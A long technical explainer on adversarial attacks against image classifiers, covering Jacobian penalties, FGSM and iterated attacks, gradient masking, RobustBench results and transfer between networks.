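On MNIST, the penalty made the Jacobian norm thirty times smaller without reducing accuracy, so a classifier evidently doesn't need large sensitivities to read digits. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The most accurate CIFAR-10 network was trained with dropout, and it also had the largest Jacobian, so accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to sensitivity.

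The MNIST networks with the penalty also kept more of their accuracy than the others under random noise, PGD (repeated gradient sign steps, here of 1/255 each up to a total of 32/255), and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The penalty alone protected them better than training on FGSM examples did. That comparison favors the penalty, however, because the FGSM training examples used an ε of at most 0.01, less than a tenth of the PGD limit in the test.

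Results for larger networks are less uniform. On CIFAR-10, the penalty still helped against noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but results against PGD were mixed at high error rates when Hoffman and colleagues combined the penalty with adversarial training. On ImageNet, they trained ResNet-18 once at each of several penalty strengths, and the penalty made it more robust to both attacks but not to random noise. They suspect that the network was already robust to noise. A related explanation is that random noise in a large image has so little first-order effect on the network's output that noise strong enough to cause errors may move the image well beyond the region where the Jacobian is a good approximation.

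Hoffman and colleagues report results for FGSM on its own only in an appendix. They computed the gradient once for each of 1,000 test images and raised ε until the label changed. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed the smallest changes in L2 distance, followed by PGD, FGSM and random noise. The defended networks in this comparison were trained with both the Jacobian penalty and adversarial training, so the results don't isolate the effect of a smaller Jacobian on FGSM.

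### A direct test with FGSM

Jakubovitz and Giryes trained networks normally, then continued training them with a Jacobian penalty. Under FGSM at a range of ε on MNIST and CIFAR-10, these networks were more accurate than those trained with adversarial training or with either of two other gradient penalties. Combining the Jacobian penalty with adversarial training gave the best results. The adding-up account predicts that the penalty will help, since smaller Jacobian entries give a smaller sum.

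Their more detailed figures are for DeepFool, an attack that treats the boundaries between classes as flat, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The table gives the average length of the perturbation DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the image's L2 norm.

| Defence | MNIST Jacobian norm | MNIST perturbation | CIFAR-10 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 20.7% | 1.21% |
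| Adversarial training | 0.141 | 22.4% | 1.23% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | not given | 23.4% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | not given | 29.0% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.0315 | 34.2% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 0.0301 | 36.3% | 6.03% |

The Jacobian penalty lowered accuracy on MNIST from 99.08% to 98.44% and raised it on CIFAR-10 from 88.79% to 89.16%. Applying it from the start of training gave slightly worse results on MNIST than adding it afterwards, for both accuracy and robustness. (The undefended MNIST networks in the two papers have norms of 32.9 and 0.14, so only comparisons within each paper are meaningful.)

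The cross-Lipschitz penalty targets the differences between the rows of the Jacobian, which are all that FGSM exploits. For C classes, the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm equals the sum of the squared differences between all pairs of rows, divided by C, plus C times the squared length of the average row, which has no influence on the label. The adding-up account therefore gives no reason to expect the Jacobian penalty to work better, but it did in all three of the attacks that Jakubovitz and Giryes tried. This may be because they take a square root in the Jacobian penalty but not in the cross-Lipschitz penalty, so the two exert different pressure on a network whose Jacobian is already small.

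The Jacobian penalty gave the best results against JSMA on CIFAR-10 but did worse than the loss-gradient penalty on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute this to a mismatch of norms, because the Frobenius norm corresponds to perturbations with a limited L2 norm, whereas JSMA limits the number of pixels it changes. This can only be part of the explanation, because no single entry of a Jacobian can exceed its Frobenius norm, so the penalty also limits the influence of any single pixel. The large changes that JSMA makes to each pixel it alters may matter more, since the Jacobian at the original image is of little use for predicting the network's output so far from that image.

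### FGSM training as a penalty on the L1 norm

A penalty on the gradient and training on FGSM examples look like different defences, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that to first order they are the same. Suppose the training loss is the average of the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version. The attack raises the loss by about ε · ‖g‖₁, so the average is

½ · L(x) + ½ · (L(x) + ε · ‖g‖₁) = L(x) + (ε/2) · ‖g‖₁

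Training on FGSM examples therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is the quantity the attack exploits. In the four-input example with ε = 0.1, the loss on the original image is 0.357, and the penalty adds 0.060.

FGSM training also takes less computation than penalizing ‖g‖₁ directly. The direct penalty requires the derivative of each g_i with respect to the weights, which is a second derivative of the loss. FGSM training gets the same effect from ordinary backpropagation at the altered image. To first order, the weight gradient there differs from the one at the original image by the sum over i of ε · sign(g_i) times the derivative of g_i, which is the derivative of ε · ‖g‖₁.

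The equivalence holds only while the first-order approximation does, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested it. They trained convolutional networks of one design on CIFAR-10 with six methods, each at a range of strengths: penalties on the L1 and L2 norms of the loss gradient, training on one-step attacks under a max-norm limit (FGSM) and under an L2 limit, training on PGD examples, and a cross-Lipschitz penalty. They measured accuracy, the average gradient norm, and vulnerability to PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 intensity levels. The curves for FGSM training and the L1 penalty nearly coincided, as did those for one-step L2 training and the L2 penalty.

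Vulnerability also depended almost entirely on the average L1 norm of the gradient, whichever method had produced it. This is stronger evidence for the adding-up account than the success of any one defence, because each method could change a network in its own way. The result could still be a coincidence if some other property, such as the curvature of the loss, changed in step with the gradient norm under every method.

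The average L1 and L2 norms were almost exactly proportional across all these networks, and penalising either one reduced both. Proportional norms are expected if the gradient entries are uncorrelated and have similar typical sizes. If training had shrunk only a few dominant entries, the L2 norm would have fallen faster than the L1 norm, so the defences seem to have reduced the sensitivity to many pixels together.

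All of this holds for perturbations of about 1/255, but the MNIST budgets of 0.25 and 0.3 are more than fifty times larger.

### Logit scale, flatness near the images and untuned attacks

A smaller Jacobian need not mean a more robust classifier. Dividing every logit by 30 makes the Jacobian thirty times smaller without changing a single prediction, on clean or altered images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that rescaling the weights affects the cross-entropy loss but not the classifier's decisions. What counts is the size of the Jacobian relative to the gaps between the logits. Jakubovitz and Giryes express this as a lower limit on the L2 distance to the nearest class boundary, to first order:

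distance ≥ (smallest gap between the correct logit and another) / (√2 · ‖J‖_F)

In their MNIST results, the penalty made the Jacobian 4.4 times smaller, but the perturbation that DeepFool needed grew by a factor of only 1.7. If the gaps had stayed the same, the lower limit would have grown by a factor of 4.4. Smaller gaps are a likely reason for the difference, though the measured distance need not follow the limit exactly. Hoffman and colleagues similarly found that modellers can typically double the distance to an error before accuracy on clean images suffers much. Their base models already used weight decay, which on its own reduces the Jacobian norm on MNIST to 4.6, so that doubling should be compared with a further reduction of about four times, not thirty.

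The penalties also act mainly on the training images and their surroundings. In the MNIST networks of Jakubovitz and Giryes, the Jacobian norm was larger on images altered by DeepFool than on the originals, by 34% without a defence and by 75% with the Jacobian penalty. Adversarial training left the norm on the original digits at 0.14 but lowered it on the altered ones from 0.188 to 0.143. A network can therefore become more robust without a smaller Jacobian at the original image, so the Jacobian there cannot by itself explain the improvement.

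Other properties of the network change along with the norm. Jakubovitz and Giryes argue, using a rough approximation for the second derivatives, that the penalty also limits how strongly the class boundaries curve. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that it simplifies the shape of the loss around each image, which could affect how well an attack searches. They offer this as a partial explanation for the mixed PGD results on CIFAR-10. The smaller sum is therefore probably one of several reasons why FGSM does less damage to a regularised network.

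These tests also didn't use attacks designed around the defence, so gradient masking could have hidden weaknesses. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recount, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke the leading masked-gradient defences in 2018 by constructing substitutes for the missing gradients. A Jacobian penalty is less suspect than defensive distillation, since it applies only during training and leaves an ordinary network that an attacker can differentiate. The gains against random noise on MNIST also can't come from masking, because noise doesn't use gradients. But Hoffman and colleagues didn't tune the Carlini–Wagner attack for ResNet-18, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it failed to fool the network on some images, however large a change it was allowed to make. A large enough change can turn any image into one of another class, so the attack's search must have failed on these images, but these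 failures appear as robustness in the accuracy curves.

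## Measurements of how linear trained networks are

The first-order estimate of the damage, ε · ‖g‖₁, uses only the gradient at the original image. But the loss changes along the whole line from that image to its FGSM version, so the exact rise depends on ḡ, the average of the gradient along the line. Without clipping, it is

L(x′) − L(x) = ε · (sign(g₁) · ḡ₁ + … + sign(g_d) · ḡ_d)

If the gradient stays constant, ḡ equals g and the formula gives the first-order estimate. If the gradient's entries grow or shrink along the way, the estimate is too small or too large. If an entry's average has the opposite sign to its starting value, the change to that input lowers the loss and offsets part of the attack's effect.

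### Logits along the FGSM direction

Goodfellow and colleagues expected trained networks to respond almost linearly because engineers design them that way to make training easier. ReLUs are linear except at zero, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even networks with S-shaped activation functions usually need careful tuning to keep most units on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve.

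"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plots all ten logits of a normally trained maxout network as an MNIST image of a 4 is moved along the FGSM direction. The logits are visibly piecewise linear in ε, the size of the perturbation. Once ε is large enough to cause an error, the wrong answer stays the same over a wide range of ε. The network's predictions become extreme as the image stops resembling a digit.

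A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so its logits form straight segments along any line in input space. The plot is informative because the segments are long enough to see. However, the plot covers only one image and one network, and a plot over a wide range of ε can hide small bends close to the original image, where the attack takes place.

A comparison between classifiers covers more images. If a maxout network behaves much like a linear classifier, the two should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow's group made FGSM examples for a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier with no hidden layers. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

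### A classifier with a nonlinear response

The same group also attacked a radial-basis-function (RBF) network, which compares the image with a stored centre for each class. Each class's output falls exponentially with the image's squared distance from that centre, whereas a linear score keeps growing as the image moves in the right direction.

With an ε of 0.25 on MNIST, the RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM examples, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered images. At the same ε, the softmax classifier's average confidence in its mistakes was 79.3%, and the maxout network's was 97.6%. The RBF network's confidence can be as low as 1.2% only because its outputs don't have to sum to one, whereas the largest of ten softmax probabilities is always at least 10%.

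Random noise produced a similar contrast between the models. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of noise to each model and counted an error whenever it gave any class a probability above 50%. The error rate was 98.35% for the maxout network, 59.8% for the softmax classifier and zero for the RBF network.

These results are good evidence that linear responses make classifiers overconfident far from the training data. They are weaker evidence that linear responses cause the errors, since the RBF network still misclassified more than half of the FGSM examples. The RBF network also chose the same class as the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow's group took as a sign that the RBF network has a strong linear component. RBF networks generalise poorly, and when the group tried deeper models with quadratic units, every model that resisted the attack had a high error rate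 on its training data.

### Counting the linear pieces

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Their method, ExactLine, finds every linear piece of a network along a straight line between two inputs, such as an image and the same image after an FGSM attack.

Along a line segment, a ReLU network is linear between the points where a unit switches on or off. ExactLine finds the linear pieces by locating these points one layer at a time. The input to a first-layer unit changes at a constant rate along the segment, so it crosses zero at most once. If it goes from a at the start to b at the end, any crossing is a fraction −a/(b − a) of the way along. For example, a unit whose input falls from 2 to −3 switches off at 40%.

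Between neighbouring switches, the outputs of the first layer also change at a constant rate, so the same calculation works for the second layer within each piece. Suppose a second-layer unit receives the output of that first unit minus 1. Its input falls from 1 to −1 over the first 40% of the line, so it switches at 20% and splits the piece in two. After the last layer, the list of switches marks every piece, including any too short to find by sampling.

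The number of pieces could be enormous, but most units never switch along a given line. The calculation often takes seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units, but it works only if the network is piecewise linear. Vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, normally contain smooth functions and so have no linear pieces to count. Measuring their linearity requires comparing gradients directly.

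Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the line from each test image to its FGSM version with a line in a random direction, using networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the normally trained network on one of these datasets, the FGSM line had a median of 1.36 times as many linear pieces per unit of length as the random line. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so for about a quarter of the images the FGSM line had no more pieces per unit of length than the random line.

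Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the linear explanation rests on the false assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece of the network. But the 2014 argument only requires the gradient to stay reasonably constant along the line between the two, and the 2014 plot itself has bends, as they acknowledge.

The number of bends also doesn't measure how sharp they are. When one unit out of thousands switches, the gradient may hardly change. In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur followed a line from a black image to each CIFAR-10 test image. The lines crossed between 2,600 and 14,000 pieces on average, depending on the network. Yet about 90 to 220 evenly spaced gradients were usually enough to estimate the average gradient along the line, weighted by how far each pixel moved, to within 5%. These figures exclude images that needed more than 1,000 gradients.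 Averaging smooths out variation, so the gradient may not have been constant, but thousands of pieces evidently don't make it erratic.

The higher count in the FGSM direction may itself result from the adding-up effect. A step that lines up with the network's weights moves the inputs of many hidden units further than a random step of the same length does, so more of those inputs cross zero.

Networks trained to be robust had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary networks for the same change in the input, so the most linear networks were among the hardest to attack. This can be reconciled with the 2014 claim that vulnerable models are "too linear", because even perfect linearity is harmful only when the gradient is large. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or whether robustness reduces the number of pieces.

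### How much the gradient changes

A more serious objection comes from measuring the gradient itself. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece on the way to the FGSM version, weighting each piece by its length. The average error was more than 250%. They concluded that the straight-line approximation is not particularly good in these regions.

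With an error that large, ε · ‖g‖₁ doesn't reliably predict how much the loss will rise on a particular image. The attack can still work, because it depends on the signs of the gradient entries. Suppose every entry has a size of 1 at the original image. Just after the start, all of them triple in size, 30% change sign, and they stay constant from then on. The average entry now differs from its starting value by 260%, but the exact formula gives a rise in loss of 3 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 1.2 times the first-order estimate. If half of the entries had changed sign, the error would be only somewhat larger, at 300%, but the loss wouldn't rise at all.

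The size of the gradient error therefore doesn't show whether an attack succeeds. The attack raises the loss whenever the signs chosen at the start have a positive dot product with the average gradient along the line, even if they aren't the best signs for that line. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that rotating an image by a small angle towards the gradient reliably produces adversarial examples, so the exact pattern of signs isn't essential.

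The error can also be large when the logits are perfectly linear, because the class weights in the loss gradient change with the probabilities. In logistic regression, where FGSM is exactly optimal, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class. If the attack lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.30, the gradient becomes 70 times as large and averages about 22 times its starting value along the line, but the signs of its components stay the same.

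This could explain the 250% only if Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the gradient of the loss. They describe the starting gradient as the one FGSM uses, which is the loss gradient. But they take a single gradient for each linear piece, which would be exact for the logits and only approximate for the loss. If they measured the gradient of the logits, the change in the class weights can't account for the error, and the Jacobian itself must change a great deal. A few images whose starting gradient is close to zero can also dominate an average percentage.

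### First-order predictions and measured damage

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the gradient predicts how often an attack succeeds. They found that vulnerability to PGD followed the gradient's L1 norm, then repeated the test with other attacks on ten networks trained with different strengths of the L1 gradient penalty. The share of images whose label changed rose almost linearly with the gradient norm for FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, and both one-step and iterated L2 attacks, although some attacks changed the labels of considerably more images than others.

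They also compared the gradient norm with the rise in the loss under PGD, using the largest of their enlarged CIFAR-10 images. The two rose and fell together throughout training. But the gradient at the original image was on average only half as large as at nearby points, so the first-order estimate was about half the measured rise.

This is a large discrepancy for a perturbation of a fifth of one 8-bit step. The class weights may again account for part of it. For a confident two-class prediction with exactly linear logits, the loss already rises by twice the first-order estimate when the attack narrows the gap between the logits by about 1.26. PGD also recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can find a better direction than the signs of the initial gradient.

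A constant factor of two would barely weaken the adding-up account, because the damage would still be proportional to the network's gradient norm. But these measurements are averages over many images. They show that the gradient norm is a good way to rank networks, but it could still predict the damage to individual images poorly. The rise in the loss is also an imperfect measure of how many more errors a network makes, because the relationship between that rise and the drop in accuracy changed during training.

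The analysis of logits by Seguin and colleagues assumes linearity instead of testing it. To estimate the Jacobian, they also replace the network with a matrix fitted to map the training inputs to approximate logits. Their model predicts that the attack narrows large gaps between the top two logits more than small ones. In their experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks had much smaller gaps than ordinary ones. That agrees with the model, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, and the experiments used iterative attacks, which are stronger than the fast gradient sign method.

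### Why the answer depends on ε

For a small enough ε, no unit switches on or off between the original image and its FGSM version. The logits are then exactly linear in the input, and only the softmax makes the first-order estimate of the loss inexact. As ε grows, more units switch and the gradient at the original image becomes less relevant. The published measurements cover very different values of ε.

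| Source | Data | ε in 8-bit steps | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | Enlarged CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | The loss rises about twice as much as predicted |
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | Vulnerability closely follows the gradient norm |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | About 8 | The gradient error averages more than 250% |

The value of 8 is an estimate from a figure label of 3%, which probably refers to the pixel range. The networks and the quantities measured also differ, so the rows don't form a single curve, but the difference in step size may explain why the two groups reached opposite conclusions. Simon-Gabriel's group deliberately studied perturbations too small to see, while Sotoudeh and Thakur appear to have used a step at least six times as large.

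Accuracy curves from other studies also suggest this. If the logits kept changing at the same rate, a perturbation 16 times as large would close logit gaps 16 times as wide, and many more images would be misclassified. Yet in the ImageNet test by Kurakin and colleagues, accuracy barely changed as ε rose from 2 to 32 pixel intensity levels. In Inkawhich's MNIST test, by contrast, accuracy fell steeply between an ε of 0.1 and 0.3, as expected if the small effects continued to add up. The first-order approximation therefore seems to be useful over a much wider range for a small digit classifier than for a deep network trained on photographs.

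## How often the attack succeeds, and how it compares with stronger attacks

In the first published tests, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 on MNIST and made a softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassify 99.9% of the test digits and a maxout network misclassify 89.4%. With an ε of 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

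The group also tested two possible defenses. The first was a model that learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, which might help it handle unusual inputs. It misclassified 0.88% of the ordinary digits and 97.5% of the altered ones. The second was an ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained starting from different random weights. It misclassified 91.1% of the altered digits when the attack targeted all twelve networks together, and 87.9% when it targeted only one.

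The changes to the images in these MNIST results are easy to see. An ε of 0.25 can turn a black background dark grey and a white stroke light grey, which halves the contrast between them. The errors still count against the classifier because people can read the digits. This reasoning fails at larger values of ε. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniformly grey square. An earlier study had reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at an ε of 0.7. No classifier can read a grey square, so that figure only shows how far FGSM was from the best attack.

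On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that the attack raised the error rate of an undefended Inception v3 network from about 22% on unaltered photographs to between 63% and 69%, for values of ε between 2 and 32 pixel steps. The network still classified roughly a third of the attacked photographs correctly.

### What stronger attacks add

FGSM computes the gradient once and trusts its signs over the whole distance. The basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in 2016, takes a small sign step, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats:

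x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(g(x_t)))

Here clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. Kurakin's group set the step size α to one intensity level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 steps for an ε of 16. If brightening a pixel raises the loss at first but lowers it later, the attack can start darkening that pixel. Some pixels may therefore end up changed by less than ε, and the perturbations look finer than those of FGSM.

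PGD, as Mądry's group use it, makes the same update but starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can restart it from other points. The one-input classifier described earlier shows why this helps. It gave the true class a probability of 0.75, and within a budget of 0.1 only lowering the input caused an error, but the gradient pointed upwards. Small steps from the original input also go up and end where FGSM does. The loss is lowest at 0.007 below the original input, so steps from any start below that point lead down to the error. A random start lands there 46% of the time, so five starts find the error with a probability of about 96%.

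Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to see how much the starting point matters in real networks. The end points were far apart, but their losses were almost the same. The researchers conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss could exist. They also found successful perturbations whose dot product with the gradient at the original image was negative. To first order, such a perturbation lowers the loss, so adding up the original gradient's entries can't explain why it works.

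DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than the most harmful change within a fixed size limit. For each wrong class, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the correct logit and the wrong one by the L2 norm of the difference between their gradients. In the earlier four-input example, the logit for class 1 is 1.25 above that for class 2 and 1.95 above that for class 3, and the corresponding norms are 2.32 and 1.89. The estimated distances are therefore 0.54 and 1.03, so DeepFool moves towards class 2. FGSM needs an ε of 0.29 to reach the same boundary, which is a step of L2 length 0.58.

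The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(z_y − z_r, 0)

where z_y is the logit of the true class and z_r is the largest logit of any wrong class. The second term falls to zero when a wrong class catches up. Like the L-BFGS attack, it needs a search over c. Its main advantage is that it uses logits instead of softmax probabilities, so its gradient doesn't vanish when the classifier is very confident.

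All these attacks have settings, and a badly chosen step size can make a weak network look strong. Croce and Hein removed the settings in AutoAttack, which they presented in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD without free parameters that uses the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR, the same algorithm with a loss based on differences between logits, which stays the same if a network multiplies all its logits by a constant.
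- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches and needs only the network's outputs.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. If two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 images, and 30 of those images are the same, together they succeed on 50. The combination also helps when one type of attack fails completely against a network, because another usually still works. Running all four attacks takes more computation, so *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only a quarter of the test images, three of the four attacks, and 40 steps instead of the default 100. These reductions made accuracy look about half a percentage point higher.

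### FGSM and iterated attacks on the same networks

The table gives the accuracy of three networks under FGSM and under the most damaging iterated attack that the same researchers ran. The ImageNet network has no defence, and Mądry's group trained the other two on PGD examples.

| Network | ε in 8-bit steps | No attack | FGSM | Iterated attack | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 16 | about 78% | 35% | 0% | 20 |
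| MNIST, trained on PGD examples | 77 | 98.8% | 95.6% | 89.3% | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on PGD examples | 8 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 20 |

FGSM caused fewer than half as many errors as PGD on the defended MNIST network, and about four-fifths as many on the defended CIFAR-10 network. On the defended MNIST network, PGD with 40 steps from one start reduced accuracy to 93.2%. Increasing the number of steps to 100 reduced it to 91.8%, while running 40 steps from each of 20 starts reduced it further, to 90.4%. FGSM cut the accuracy of an undefended MNIST network of the same design from 99.2% to 6.4%, so a stronger attack could not lower it much further.

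The iterated attack on ImageNet steered each photograph towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The untargeted basic iterative method was less effective and left 22% of the photographs correctly classified. Steering towards a particular wrong class is normally harder than causing any misclassification, so the targeted attack's greater success suggests that the untargeted attack was getting stuck.

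Mądry's group note that for small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. The two attacks should therefore differ more as ε grows, because the signs of the gradient at the original input become less reliable.

### Gradient masking

An attack can also fail because the gradient doesn't give a useful direction, even when misclassified images lie close to the original. Suppose a linear classifier for two classes has 100 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and classifies an image correctly with a margin of 1. The weights have an L1 norm of 10, so FGSM with an ε of 0.2 lowers the margin by 2, to −1, which changes the label.

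Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classifying the image, and the original pixels are already multiples of 0.1. A tiny change to a pixel disappears in the rounding, so the derivative of the loss is zero for every pixel. FGSM then returns the original image, and the defence seems to work perfectly. But the rounding has only hidden the signs of the derivatives from the attacker, without making the classifier any less sensitive. The earlier perturbation moves each pixel by exactly 0.2, so it survives the rounding and still lowers the margin to −1.

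Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get around such a defence by keeping the rounding in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass, which restores the gradient signs. They call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, because it replaces a step that has no useful derivative with a similar one that does. For defences that randomly change the image, they average the gradient over many random draws. For defences that run a long loop of calculations before classifying, where gradients can shrink to nothing or grow without limit, they rewrite the problem so that the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through the loop.

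They applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on broken gradients. The attacks reduced accuracy to 5% or less for five of these, 9% for another, and 55% for the last. Of the other two defences, the training method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8 pixel steps.

Training can unintentionally produce gradient masking. After Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on one-step adversarial examples, its accuracy was 74% under a one-step attack but 1.5% under the iterated version, when both could change each pixel by up to 16 intensity levels.

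A successful FGSM attack proves that a network is weak, as long as ε is small enough for people to see the right answer, but a failed attack shows only that one image within the budget is harmless. For an MNIST digit, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ ways to move every pixel up or down by ε, and FGSM tries one of them. Athalye and colleagues point out that, for attacks in general, one success is enough to break a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under the best one.

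### How researchers should test a defence

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. They advise researchers to use the strongest known attacks and not to rely only on the fast gradient sign method or JSMA, since most defences that detect those two fail against stronger attacks. They also say a defence should withstand an attacker who knows about it and should be tested on more than MNIST.

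FGSM remains useful as a check on other attacks. Athalye's group list five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks don't.
- Raising ε doesn't raise the success rate.

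If FGSM beats PGD, for example, PGD has probably got stuck, because an iterated attack could have done at least as well. The third sign matches Hoffman and colleagues' Carlini–Wagner results on larger networks, where the attack failed on some images no matter how much it was allowed to change them.

A poor attack can produce these signs on an ordinary network, so they need careful interpretation. FGSM produced the fifth sign on undefended Inception v3, where its success rate barely changed between 2 and 32 pixel steps. The cause was FGSM's single long step, since the iterated least-likely-class attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 1.8% at 8 pixel steps.

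A defence can show none of the five signs and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases of masking. Carlini and colleagues give a similar warning about the longer checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which they call "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences fail a few.

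A good evaluation includes an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues looked for weaknesses in thirteen published defences and built an attack for each. Many of the defences failed, although their inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

### The state of RobustBench

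RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack and records any lower accuracy that a later attack achieves. In spring 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network had 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack at 8 pixel steps. That network dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still ranks it first. The method of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under attack, slightly below the 45.8% they measured with PGD in 2017. An ordinary network scores 94.78% without an attack and 0.0% with one.

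Four published defences have less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack. One of them, from ICLR 2020, trains a network adversarially to have a particular kind of Jacobian, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 0.26%. The Jacobian penalty of Hoffman and colleagues is a different method, and their networks aren't on the list, but this result is a good reason to test them with AutoAttack too.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. A network in which only the most active units pass on a signal has 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.4% under a longer search. The second-ranked network has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than the leader's, but an attack that replaced one of the network's steps in the backward pass reduced this to 73.10%.

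Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 of the 186 defended networks on RobustBench with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The table gives averages, with the cost in accuracy on unaltered images. (The cost in the first row covers 96 of the 98 networks, because two had no match.)

| Test | Networks | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
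| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

About half of the comparisons use a related design because no figure existed for the exact one. When Bunzel counted only exact matches, the average drop still ranged from 4 to 14 points.

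### Transfer to networks the attacker hasn't seen

An attacker without access to a network's gradients can compute them on another network and hope that the result transfers. To first order, an FGSM example made with the gradient g of one network changes the loss of a second network, with gradient h, by

ε · (sign(g₁) · h₁ + … + sign(g_d) · h_d)

The sum is positive if the entries of h where the two gradients agree in sign have even a slightly larger total magnitude than the entries where they disagree. If all the entries of h were equally large and 55% of the signs matched, the example would have 10% of the effect of a white-box attack. For a photograph with 268,203 input values, that is about fifty times the typical effect of random noise.

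In the 2014 experiments, models fooled by the same example often chose the same wrong class. When the maxout network and the model compared with it both erred, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong class 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Across all the examples that fooled the maxout network, including those the other model classified correctly, the rates were 54.6% for the softmax classifier and 16.0% for the RBF network.

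Kurakin and colleagues studied transfer between four ImageNet networks, three variants of Inception v3 and one Inception v4. They made 1,000 adversarial images on each network at an ε of 16 and tested them on the other three. The table shows their results averaged over the four source networks and the twelve source-target pairs.

| Attack | Error on the source network | Transfer rate of successful examples | Error on other networks, all examples |
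|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| Basic iterative | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 99% or more | 12% | 31% |

FGSM was the weakest attack on the network it was computed for, but its successful examples were the most likely to fool other networks. Kurakin's group suggest that iterated attacks fit one network's parameters too closely. However, comparing only successful examples overstates FGSM's advantage, because it succeeds on fewer images, and those are probably the easiest to fool any network with. When all the examples are counted, FGSM's lead over the basic iterative method shrinks from 15 points to 5. The last column also includes images that the networks misclassify even without an attack, about 22% of the total. The four networks have similar designs, so transfer to a very different design could be less frequent.

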